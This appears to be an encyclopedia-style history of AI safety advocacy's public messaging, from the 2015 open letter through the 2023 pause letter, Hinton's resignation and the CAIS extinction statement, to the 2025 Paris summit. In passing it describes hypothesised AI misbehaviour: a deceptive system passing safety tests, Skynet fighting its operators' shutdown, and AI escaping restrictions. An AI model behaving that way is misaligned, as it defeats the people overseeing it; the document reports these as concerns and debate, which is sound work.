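# How AI Safety's Public Messaging Moved from Caution to Open Talk of Extinction

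## Careful wording before 2023: the 2015 open letter and the reasons for caution

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and the advocacy around it. Since the early 2000s, some people in the field have feared that someone will build machines more capable than humans, lose control of them, and get everyone killed. They have long disagreed about whether to say so in public. Until 2023, the field's main funders and many of its researchers mostly chose milder words, while a handful of writers, scientists and business figures spoke fairly freely of the end of humanity.

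An *existential risk* (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an unending worldwide tyranny. *Extinction risk* is narrower and covers only the death of all humans. *Near-term harms* are those that AI already causes or soon will, such as bias, fraud, misinformation and job loss. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. *P(doom)* is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The *Overton window* is the range of views that people can voice in public without others dismissing them as extreme. Much of the dispute over wording is about whether blunt talk widens that range or only gets the speaker dismissed.

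In the 2010s the AI safety field was tiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was then a research group and now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In March 2014 the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others set up the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Much of the field's money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became the largest early funder. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), its leader, Holden Karnofsky, counted only a few organisations devoted to the problem, saw little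 overlap between their staff and mainstream AI researchers, and knew of one other private funder on a similar scale, Elon Musk. The field therefore needed the goodwill of AI researchers, which it had been in some danger of losing in 2014.

### The warnings of 2014 and how researchers took them

Yudkowsky had been writing about AI as a global risk since at least 2008. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a much larger readership to the argument that a machine that surpassed humans would not necessarily share their goals, and that humans might get no second chance to correct it. That October Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that in building it "we're summoning the demon". CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* recorded his call for regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level. In December Stephen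 Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about his new speech software. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened the scenario to the "Terminator" films.

Many people who built AI systems were irritated. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose former company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, replied in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that everyone should relax. Brooks argued that deep learning could label a picture of a cat without giving the machine any grasp of what a cat is, or any intention. A Roomba does not distinguish a person from any other obstacle. A malevolent AI would need intent, dexterity and a deep understanding of humans. Brooks thought these would most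 likely take centuries, and he called worrying about malevolent AI now "pure fear mongering". Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the reply that people remember. In an interview published as Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he was still using the comparison a year later.

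When Bill Gates voiced similar worries in January 2015, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed him to "the A.I. panic of 2015". It objected partly that Gates, Hawking and Musk were not AI researchers. That objection did not apply to Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, who had published a warning with Hawking and Tegmark in April 2014. The sceptics generally did not claim that machines could never match people. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cited a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs within the century, though they thought the date very hard to predict. The two camps disagreed about how far off the danger was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

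### Puerto Rico and the letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought the camps together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers included the three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They admitted no press and applied Chatham House Rules, which FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explained as a promise to share nobody's statements without permission. Alongside sessions on jobs and law, the private programme included three hours on "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", about the possibility that AI would improve itself faster and faster. Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn gave talks and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. The published questions included whether people could contain such a system and how to make a good outcome more likely.

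The open letter that followed on 11 January is far blander. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, so it was important to learn "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter's only term for the danger is "potential pitfalls". The closest it comes to describing a loss of control is the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It never mentions extinction or uses the words "existential", "superintelligence" or even "risk".

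Anything darker appeared only in the research agenda attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). The agenda began with labour markets, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. It justified long-term work by analogy with home insurance, where a modest premium is worth paying as long as the chance of fire is non-negligible. It discussed superintelligence near the end, largely by quoting others, including a Stanford study programme that aimed to examine whether humans could lose control of superintelligences and whether "such powerful systems would threaten humanity". The agenda was still labelled "anti-AI", a description that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark rejected.

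The mild wording of CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) attracted signatures from both the people most afraid of AI and the people building it, which no earlier document had done. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and Hawking signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known figures in deep learning, along with Norvig, Ilya Sutskever and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA. More than 70 scientists and safety researchers signed at the start, and the total eventually passed 11,000.

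Signing such a letter didn't commit anyone to very much, though. Horvitz helped organise the conference and signed the letter. Two months later, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) quoted him on the prospect of losing control of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (Marginal Revolution, 2015) quoted him calling the "popular dystopian vision of AI" wrong because it confused intelligence with autonomy. The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers supported work on making AI reliable, but not that they feared for humanity.

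Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the 2015 open letter, told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage lender's software breaking privacy law by accident (*An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). He said people could worry about an AI takeover, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence. She had hoped to show AI researchers as "a community of responsible people".

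The letter failed within a day as a way of managing the press. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) described a pledge to keep AI from growing "beyond humanity's control". Then Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants and said in the announcement that one could construct scenarios in which civilisation never recovers. The Popular Science writer, who had just scolded other journalists for scaremongering, added an update admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. Reporters already had quotations about demons and the end of the human race, and a tactful letter did not make them forget those. It is impossible to tell whether a blunter letter would have had worse coverage, but it would almost certainly have had fewer signatures from people like Horvitz and Etzioni.

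### The same choice in a technical paper

The following year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the preference explicit. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper deals with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and its running example is an office cleaning robot. The robot may knock over a vase in its way if it is rewarded only for speed, or switch off its own cameras if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. It may also experiment with a wet mop in an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

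The paper observed that public discussion had concentrated on extreme cases such as superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives, citing Bostrom's book. But it argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. Bostrom's machine that could overpower humanity and Amodei and colleagues' robot that knocks over a vase have the same underlying fault, which is that they pursue the goal their designers wrote down instead of the one they meant. The smaller version had a scientific advantage because anyone with a simulator could run experiments on it.

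Some evidence suggests that this approach got researchers to listen. A 2016 forum discussion, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, summarised Bengio and LeCun as thinking advanced AI was far from imminent but approving of long-term safety work, and a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory reported that his supervisor had shifted his position on the issue. This evidence is thin and does not show which of the many conversations in those years was persuasive.

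### Why funders preferred quiet

Karnofsky made the fullest case for restraint in his 2016 post announcing that AI would become a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He wrote that it would be easy "to do harm while trying to do good". Efforts to raise the profile of the risks could lead the media to portray them crudely or wrongly, which he believed had already happened to some degree. That coverage could alarm governments into regulating too early or in the wrong way. AI researchers who opposed such regulation could then turn against the whole subject and refuse to discuss it.

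Karnofsky thought that regulation in 2016 would slow down systems that did much good and posed few risks, or push research abroad and underground. Hostility from researchers would be even worse, because he wanted leading machine-learning scientists to take charge of the safety problem themselves. He also worried about his own grants, because people paid to think about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible. So he hoped to write with enough nuance to interest people in the risks "without causing people to view AI as more threatening than positive".

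Karnofsky was choosing a tone and an audience, not keeping his concerns secret. In the same post, on a public website, he gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution had, and he warned of "globally catastrophic consequences" from misuse or accident.

The first step in this reasoning had some support in the coverage of the 2015 letter. The later steps were forecasts, and what Karnofsky learned from researchers that spring was partly evidence against them. His team had asked 35 researchers to talk, deliberately seeking out sceptics, and 25 had agreed. The team met fewer strong opponents than it expected. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the question, and those with views were generally supportive. But a few prominent people whom the team suspected of deep scepticism declined to talk, so the sample probably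 leaned towards friendly researchers. A decade later, people in the field openly disputed whether the caution had done more good than harm.

### The fidelity model and its critics

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the EA movement's main conferences, published a more general argument against seeking publicity for EA ideas, including AI risk. Its "fidelity model" rates ways of spreading an idea by how accurately they convey it. A long private conversation rates well because it leaves room for many ideas, for depth and for questions, in a setting where people can change their minds. A political argument on Twitter has none of these advantages. CEA's example of a distorted idea was "earning to give", the suggestion that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Newspapers had reduced it to advice that idealists should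 join Wall Street. CEA also worried that people who first meet an idea in a garbled form may dislike it and be harder to win over later, so it concluded that it should be sceptical of the mass media and favour conferences, long texts and personal contact.

The model helps to explain why the caution applied much more to headlines and soundbites than to the idea of extinction itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the EA movement, wrote about human extinction for general readers and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next century at about one in ten. The movement handed out copies by the dozen at its conferences, since a book of several hundred pages is a high-fidelity medium. Specialists could also be frank with one another, as in the title of a technical agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety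 (ARCHES)* (2020).

In December 2022, a pseudonymous forum writer, Arepo (2022), attacked the model in *Revisiting EA's media policy*. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent EA donor, had collapsed the month before, and for many people that scandal was their first impression of EA. Arepo complained that the policy was based on anecdotes rather than research. Peter Singer's philosophical case for animals had reached the public in a much altered form, as animal rights and part-time vegetarianism, and had arguably still done a great deal of good. If supporters refuse interviews, critics will supply most of the quotations. Arepo had seen this happen at an EA residence in Blackpool, where the organisers took a friend's advice and turned away a visiting *Economist* journalist. The article ran anyway and quoted a neighbouring hotelier about the noise. Arepo also objected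 that approving only a few campaigns made the whole movement depend on the reputations of two or three men.

The replies were divided. The commenter Habryka defended "don't talk to journalists" as a sensible norm, like not smoking, and said that almost everyone he knew who had talked to one in the past ten years regretted it. Others had been on the radio or in the papers and were content with the result. One commenter joked that EA should toss a coin over each interview request and compare the outcomes. Another half-remembered a survey in which about a fifth of people in news stories found the account seriously false, but could not find it again. Nobody in the discussion produced better data, although the policy was five years old.

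### The trouble with "Terminator"

Cautious researchers wanted to avoid comparisons with the "Terminator" films, in which a military computer network called Skynet sets out to exterminate humanity. News editors often illustrated AI stories with the films' metal skeletons. When a new film in the series opened in 2019, the BBC's *Why Terminator* collected researchers' complaints. Bengio, who would sign a public statement on extinction risk in 2023, said that the films did not fit how anyone built AI or would build it in the foreseeable future. "We are very far from super-intelligent AI systems", he said, and there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence. He added that current systems could not control the body of a mouse, and that people should worry more about inequality, surveillance and war. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook called the prospect of uncontrollable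 machines unrealistic, and Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath pointed to harm that AI was already doing to democracies.

People who did expect a catastrophe also disliked the comparison, because they thought the film made a real danger look silly. Yudkowsky told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article. The journalist Kelsey Piper said in 2021 that stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk. In the danger they described, a machine would remove humans because they were in the way of its goal, not because it hated them.

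In 2022 the Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug answered that the comparison to "Terminator" is fair. Like the film's premise, the argument for AI risk is that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Skynet does not hate anyone either. When its operators panic and try to switch it off in the second film, it fights back, which is the self-protective behaviour safety researchers predict. Skluug thought denying the resemblance was dishonest because it put a statement's effect on the audience ahead of its truth. Skluug also thought it was short-sighted, because a listener who hears that the danger is nothing like "Terminator", and then hears about machines wiping out humanity, will suspect the speaker of hiding something.

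In the post, skluug conceded that time travel is absurd, that the film shows no real superintelligence (humans would have no chance against one), and that some researchers expect a slower loss of control. skluug is right about the plot, but the post offers no more evidence about persuasion than its opponents did, and skluug admitted to having no relevant expertise.

### Karnofsky's revised advice

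By January 2023, Karnofsky himself wanted more people to talk about the subject. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023), he urged readers to explain to friends and followers that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could defeat all of humanity. He still thought some messages were risky to spread in isolation, such as that AI is powerful and coming soon, or that AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how.

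Karnofsky illustrated the problem with a story. You try to convince a friend that AI could be enormously powerful and that building it in haste could be disastrous. The friend takes in only the first point, which is easier to grasp, concludes that the right people had better build it first, and goes off to help them. Karnofsky called this the "competition" frame, which is about who will get there first, and contrasted it with the "caution" frame, in which a race can leave everyone worse off. He had seen versions of the story happen "in multiple significant instances", though he felt unable to name them, and he feared it most among national security officials. Vague alarm was also dangerous because people who do not know why AI might be hazardous will relax too early, for instance when training has taught a system to hide its bad behaviour and the visible incidents stop.

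His remedy was more detailed messages, so that listeners would understand that an AI could turn on the people who built it, that a deceptive system could pass safety tests, and that developers should have to demonstrate safety before releasing anything powerful. He thought slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!" might do more harm than good, if only by making important ideas annoying. In 2016 he had feared that crude publicity would bring regulation too soon and slow AI down for no good reason, but by 2023 his chief fear was that it would speed AI up.

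## Spring 2023: the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement

Before ChatGPT, people who warned the public about superintelligence had to ask their audience to imagine a machine unlike anything they had used. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and anyone with a web browser could watch it write an essay or a working computer program. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023 and did well on exams meant for humans, including the American bar exam. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, described millions of people turning to chatbots for work, entertainment and company. These users could judge the speed of progress for themselves.

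These newcomers also had no stake in the field's old disputes. Yudkowsky's friends told him that when people outside the industry first heard about extinction risk, they tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks.) He found this reaction saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of arguing with people inside the industry.

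### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reached the press on 29 March. FLI and its co-signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also proposed measures for lawmakers, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-made material and liability for harm. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers stressed that other AI research and products already on the market could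 continue.

The pause letter's language is much stronger than the "potential pitfalls" of FLI's 2015 letter. It includes a warning about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and a question about whether to risk losing control of civilisation. But the word "extinction" does not appear, and propaganda and lost jobs come before these larger risks. The footnotes cite both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a well-known paper on the harms of language models that Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of extinction talk, co-wrote. FLI apparently hoped to appeal to both camps.

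More than 1,100 people had signed the pause letter by the day of its release, including Musk, Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later reached 31,810. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and none of those companies announced a pause. Musk's signature became awkward after reports that he was backing his own ChatGPT competitor, "TruthGPT" (Los Angeles Times, *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology*, 2023).

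### "Literally everyone on Earth will die"

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter either, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. In an article in TIME the same day, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

Yudkowsky argued that nobody knew how to make an AI care about people. An AI that didn't care about them could kill them without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. People would have no more chance against it than a ten-year-old has against a chess engine. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first serious failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He thought a solution could easily take 30 years, so a six-month pause would make little difference.

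He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

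Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Within two days Yudkowsky added that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons, and had meant that the allies should not let a threat of retaliation stop them. He defended mentioning force, arguing that every law and treaty ultimately depends on it, and that an honest advocate says what a policy would require people to accept so that opponents can argue it is too much. Karnofsky, by contrast, had hoped in 2016 to interest people in the risks without frightening them. Among people who shared Yudkowsky's fear, some admired his candour, while others thought that risking nuclear war was insane for anyone whose p(doom) was 10 or 20% rather than close to certainty.

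The next day a reporter asked about both documents in the White House briefing room. According to the White House transcript, he first asked about the pause letter and whether the administration would regulate AI. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, pointed to principles from the previous October and to a "comprehensive process". Then he read out Yudkowsky's line and asked whether she agreed that it "does not sound good". The room laughed, and so did she. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She mentioned the comprehensive process again and thanked him for the drama.

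In *Facing AI extinction*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger replied that unfortunately it was not crazy, and he blamed his own profession for the impression that it was. After several rounds of unfulfilled hype, he wrote, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and they dismissed the question as science fiction when outsiders raised it. Krueger may be right about his colleagues, but the laughter is poor evidence of it, because Jean-Pierre was partly laughing at the reporter's delivery and responded to the alarming quotation much as she did to the sober letter.

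### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, had resigned from Google. Hinton had helped to invent the methods behind the new chatbots, so sceptics could not object, as they had to Musk, Gates and Hawking in 2015, that he was not an AI researcher. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise the company or its competitors in public while he was still a Google employee.

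Hinton disliked the suggestion that he had left Google to attack it. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which, as DW quoted him, "has acted very responsibly". He used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In an interview quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he said, "I have suddenly switched my views", adding that such machines were now very close. One reason was that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and share the results at once. In remarks that Fortune (2023) reported, he compared this to 10,000 people who all instantly know whatever one of them has learned.

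Hinton worried about fake pictures and text, "bad actors", and systems that learn to manipulate people and escape their restrictions. In March, when CBS asked him how likely it was that AI would wipe out humanity, he had answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." Two days after the news of his resignation, he told a conference audience "I'm sounding the alarm", according to MIT Sloan, and described AI as an existential threat. He wanted leading scientists to work together on ways of controlling the technology, and companies to stop scaling it up until they knew whether they could control it.

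### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, put the word "extinction" at the centre of a public appeal. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

More than 350 people initially signed the statement. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, which also included Bill Gates, a US congressman, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and professors from Chinese universities. LeCun and the leaders of his employer, Meta, did not sign. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft did, although in 2015 he had doubted that humans would lose control of AI.

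Hendrycks told Roose that he had kept the text short to unite experts who disagreed about which dangers mattered and what to do about them. He had not wanted a "menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". Someone who feared engineered viruses could sign the same sentence as someone who feared a rogue superintelligence, and a company head who wanted government licences could sign alongside a professor who wanted a pause.

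In the preamble, CAIS wrote that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to open up discussion and "create common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Suppose that many researchers privately fear extinction but each believes that only a few eccentrics agree. They all keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they are not worried. A public list of names can correct that mistake much faster than private conversations can. Hendrycks said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

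It is hard to be vague about "extinction", so nobody who signed the one-sentence statement could later say they had been thinking of biased software. Milder wording would have left more room for interpretation. Etzioni could sign the 2015 letter while rejecting the "dystopian vision of AI" because "potential pitfalls" covered almost anything. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate used "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely, often interchangeably.

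DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence does not explain what the dangers are, how to reduce them or who should do so. It also gives no probability or date, so a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it in good faith. The list of signatories is strong evidence that they thought the possibility of extinction deserved serious attention, but much weaker evidence of how likely they thought it was.

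The one-sentence statement compares how much priority the dangers should get, not how large they are. But the Center for AI Safety's own headline, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the one people had signed.

The pause letter had asked companies to give something up, and their leaders had stayed away from it. The CAIS statement made no specific demand of them, so they could sign it and keep training larger models. Critics quickly noticed this. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the technology journalist Natasha Lomas, who observed that a pause would have risked freezing OpenAI's lead, while a call for "risk mitigation" did not. CAIS could hardly have got the company heads to sign a statement that made such a demand, but leaving it out also made the statement easier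 to distrust.

### Governments take up the sentence

Politicians were already paying attention. Earlier in May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris, and Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". CAIS timed its statement to coincide with a meeting of American and European officials on trade and technology. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public should assess such risks, said that the question of extinction had reached "some surprising tables", including those of the White House and 10 Downing Street.

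The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, went furthest, quoting the whole CAIS sentence in a speech on 26 October, which the UK government published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He introduced the sentence as a warning about "the most unlikely but extreme cases", then told people that they need not lose sleep over the risk and that he did not want to be alarmist. The Independent's headline, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023), left out this reassurance. In the speech, Sunak also announced an AI safety institute, which he called the world's first. His government had just published a paper on the risks of the most advanced AI, which Computer Weekly described as setting the discussion for an international summit.

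That summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. The ministers had moved back towards the cautious wording of earlier years, but for a much larger audience. The CAIS statement was short enough for a prime minister to read aloud, unlike the pause letter's list of demands. Still, nobody can say how much it contributed to governments' interest, since GPT-4 and the companies' own lobbying would have drawn their attention anyway.

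Most of the public also agreed with the sentence. In an online poll of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities on 2 and 3 June, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Its follow-up survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, found that the most common reason was that other problems deserved priority. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9% thought that humans would keep it under control. The CAIS press release cited another poll, in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future.

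These figures show that the wording did not put most people off. They are a poor measure of how much people cared, since anyone can agree that one more thing should be a global priority without giving anything up.

### Was it marketing?

Many critics suspected a sales pitch. The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for a chief executive like Altman, because a product that could end the world must be impressive. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected with the companies' calls for regulation. Social media firms had earlier asked for rules and then took part in the talks where officials wrote them. An opinion piece in Undark predicted that "mitigating the risk of extinction" would amount to vague white papers and workshops, which would cost the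 industry far less than repairing the damage AI was already doing.

The usual reply is that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published their warnings before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Hinton gave up a senior job at Google to talk about the danger, and many of the other signatories were academics with no AI product to sell. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries have historically played down the harm they do, as tobacco and energy companies did.

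This shows that chief executives did not invent the idea of extinction risk, though they may still have found it useful. In May, Altman asked the Senate for regulation. Around the same time, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI law, then partly retracted the threat. He may have been sincere about extinction risk while acting out of self-interest on near-term regulation.

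### Did it distract from present harms?

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that doomsday talk encouraged countries to race for powerful AI and let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. Gebru called the talk a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

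Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at FLI, set this out as a formal argument and tested each step. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. They found little evidence for either. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. President Biden's executive order on AI covered fraud, bias and job losses, and the governor of California signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. They conceded that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning biased training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

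Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news about AI's existential risk affects ordinary people. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

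In the two studies that used a five-point scale to rate AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, the existential headlines raised people's ratings by about a quarter of a point. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first study, the same headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. In the second, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study found no such drop. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

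The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, though they do count against the simplest version of the objection. *Nature*'s editors were also worried about what governments and funders do over several years, and reading five headlines cannot test that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, raises the same reservation about funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

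The participants' priorities also support a more practical complaint, that the warnings do not move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health.

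### The fear of crying wolf

Some of the people most worried about AI were uneasy about the success of that spring's warnings. They reasoned that if dangerous systems were still 20 or 30 years off, by 2028 the public would have seen AI's benefits and ordinary harms, but not extinction. The scientists and politicians who had risked their reputations in 2023 would look silly, and nobody would listen to them when the real danger approached. This group recommended saying plainly that nobody knew the timing. They also wanted better relations with researchers who studied present harms, since those researchers would look right in the meantime.

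Others answered that even slow progress would bring startling new systems every few years, which would keep people uneasy. The worriers were not convinced, because a startling product that does its owner no harm is reassuring. Newspaper readers also remember the alarm better than the uncertainty, even though the pause letter, the TIME article and the CAIS statement gave no date for catastrophe. Hinton guessed in 2023 that machines smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can declare him wrong before 2043.

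Progress did not slow down in the following three years, so the feared test never happened. But by the end of 2024, commentators were making a cruder form of the complaint. They treated every new model that did not end the world as evidence against the people who had warned about AI, although the warnings had been about more powerful systems that nobody had yet built.

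## The 2025 book and the call to prohibit superintelligence

Talk of extinction began to lose influence within weeks of the Bletchley summit. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff demanded him back, he returned within days, and two directors associated with effective altruism lost their seats. Altman had earlier said it was important that the board could fire him. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Toby Ord said in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

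The following May, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and then changed his mind, left OpenAI. That week, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) argued that they had lost because people had grown used to the limits and frustrations of existing AI tools, which made a runaway superintelligence seem far-fetched. ("Doomer" is an unfriendly name for someone who expects AI to kill everyone.) Days later, the next international summit, in Seoul, drew far fewer people than Bletchley. *The AI safety movement is waning* (Capelouto, 2024) reported that the Bloomberg columnist Tyler Cowen had called the movement "dead", although he thought the practical work of making AI safer had only begun. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models.

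When governments met again in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by describing AI safety as the theme of an earlier conference and saying he had come to talk about opportunity instead, according to The Spectator's transcript. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry.

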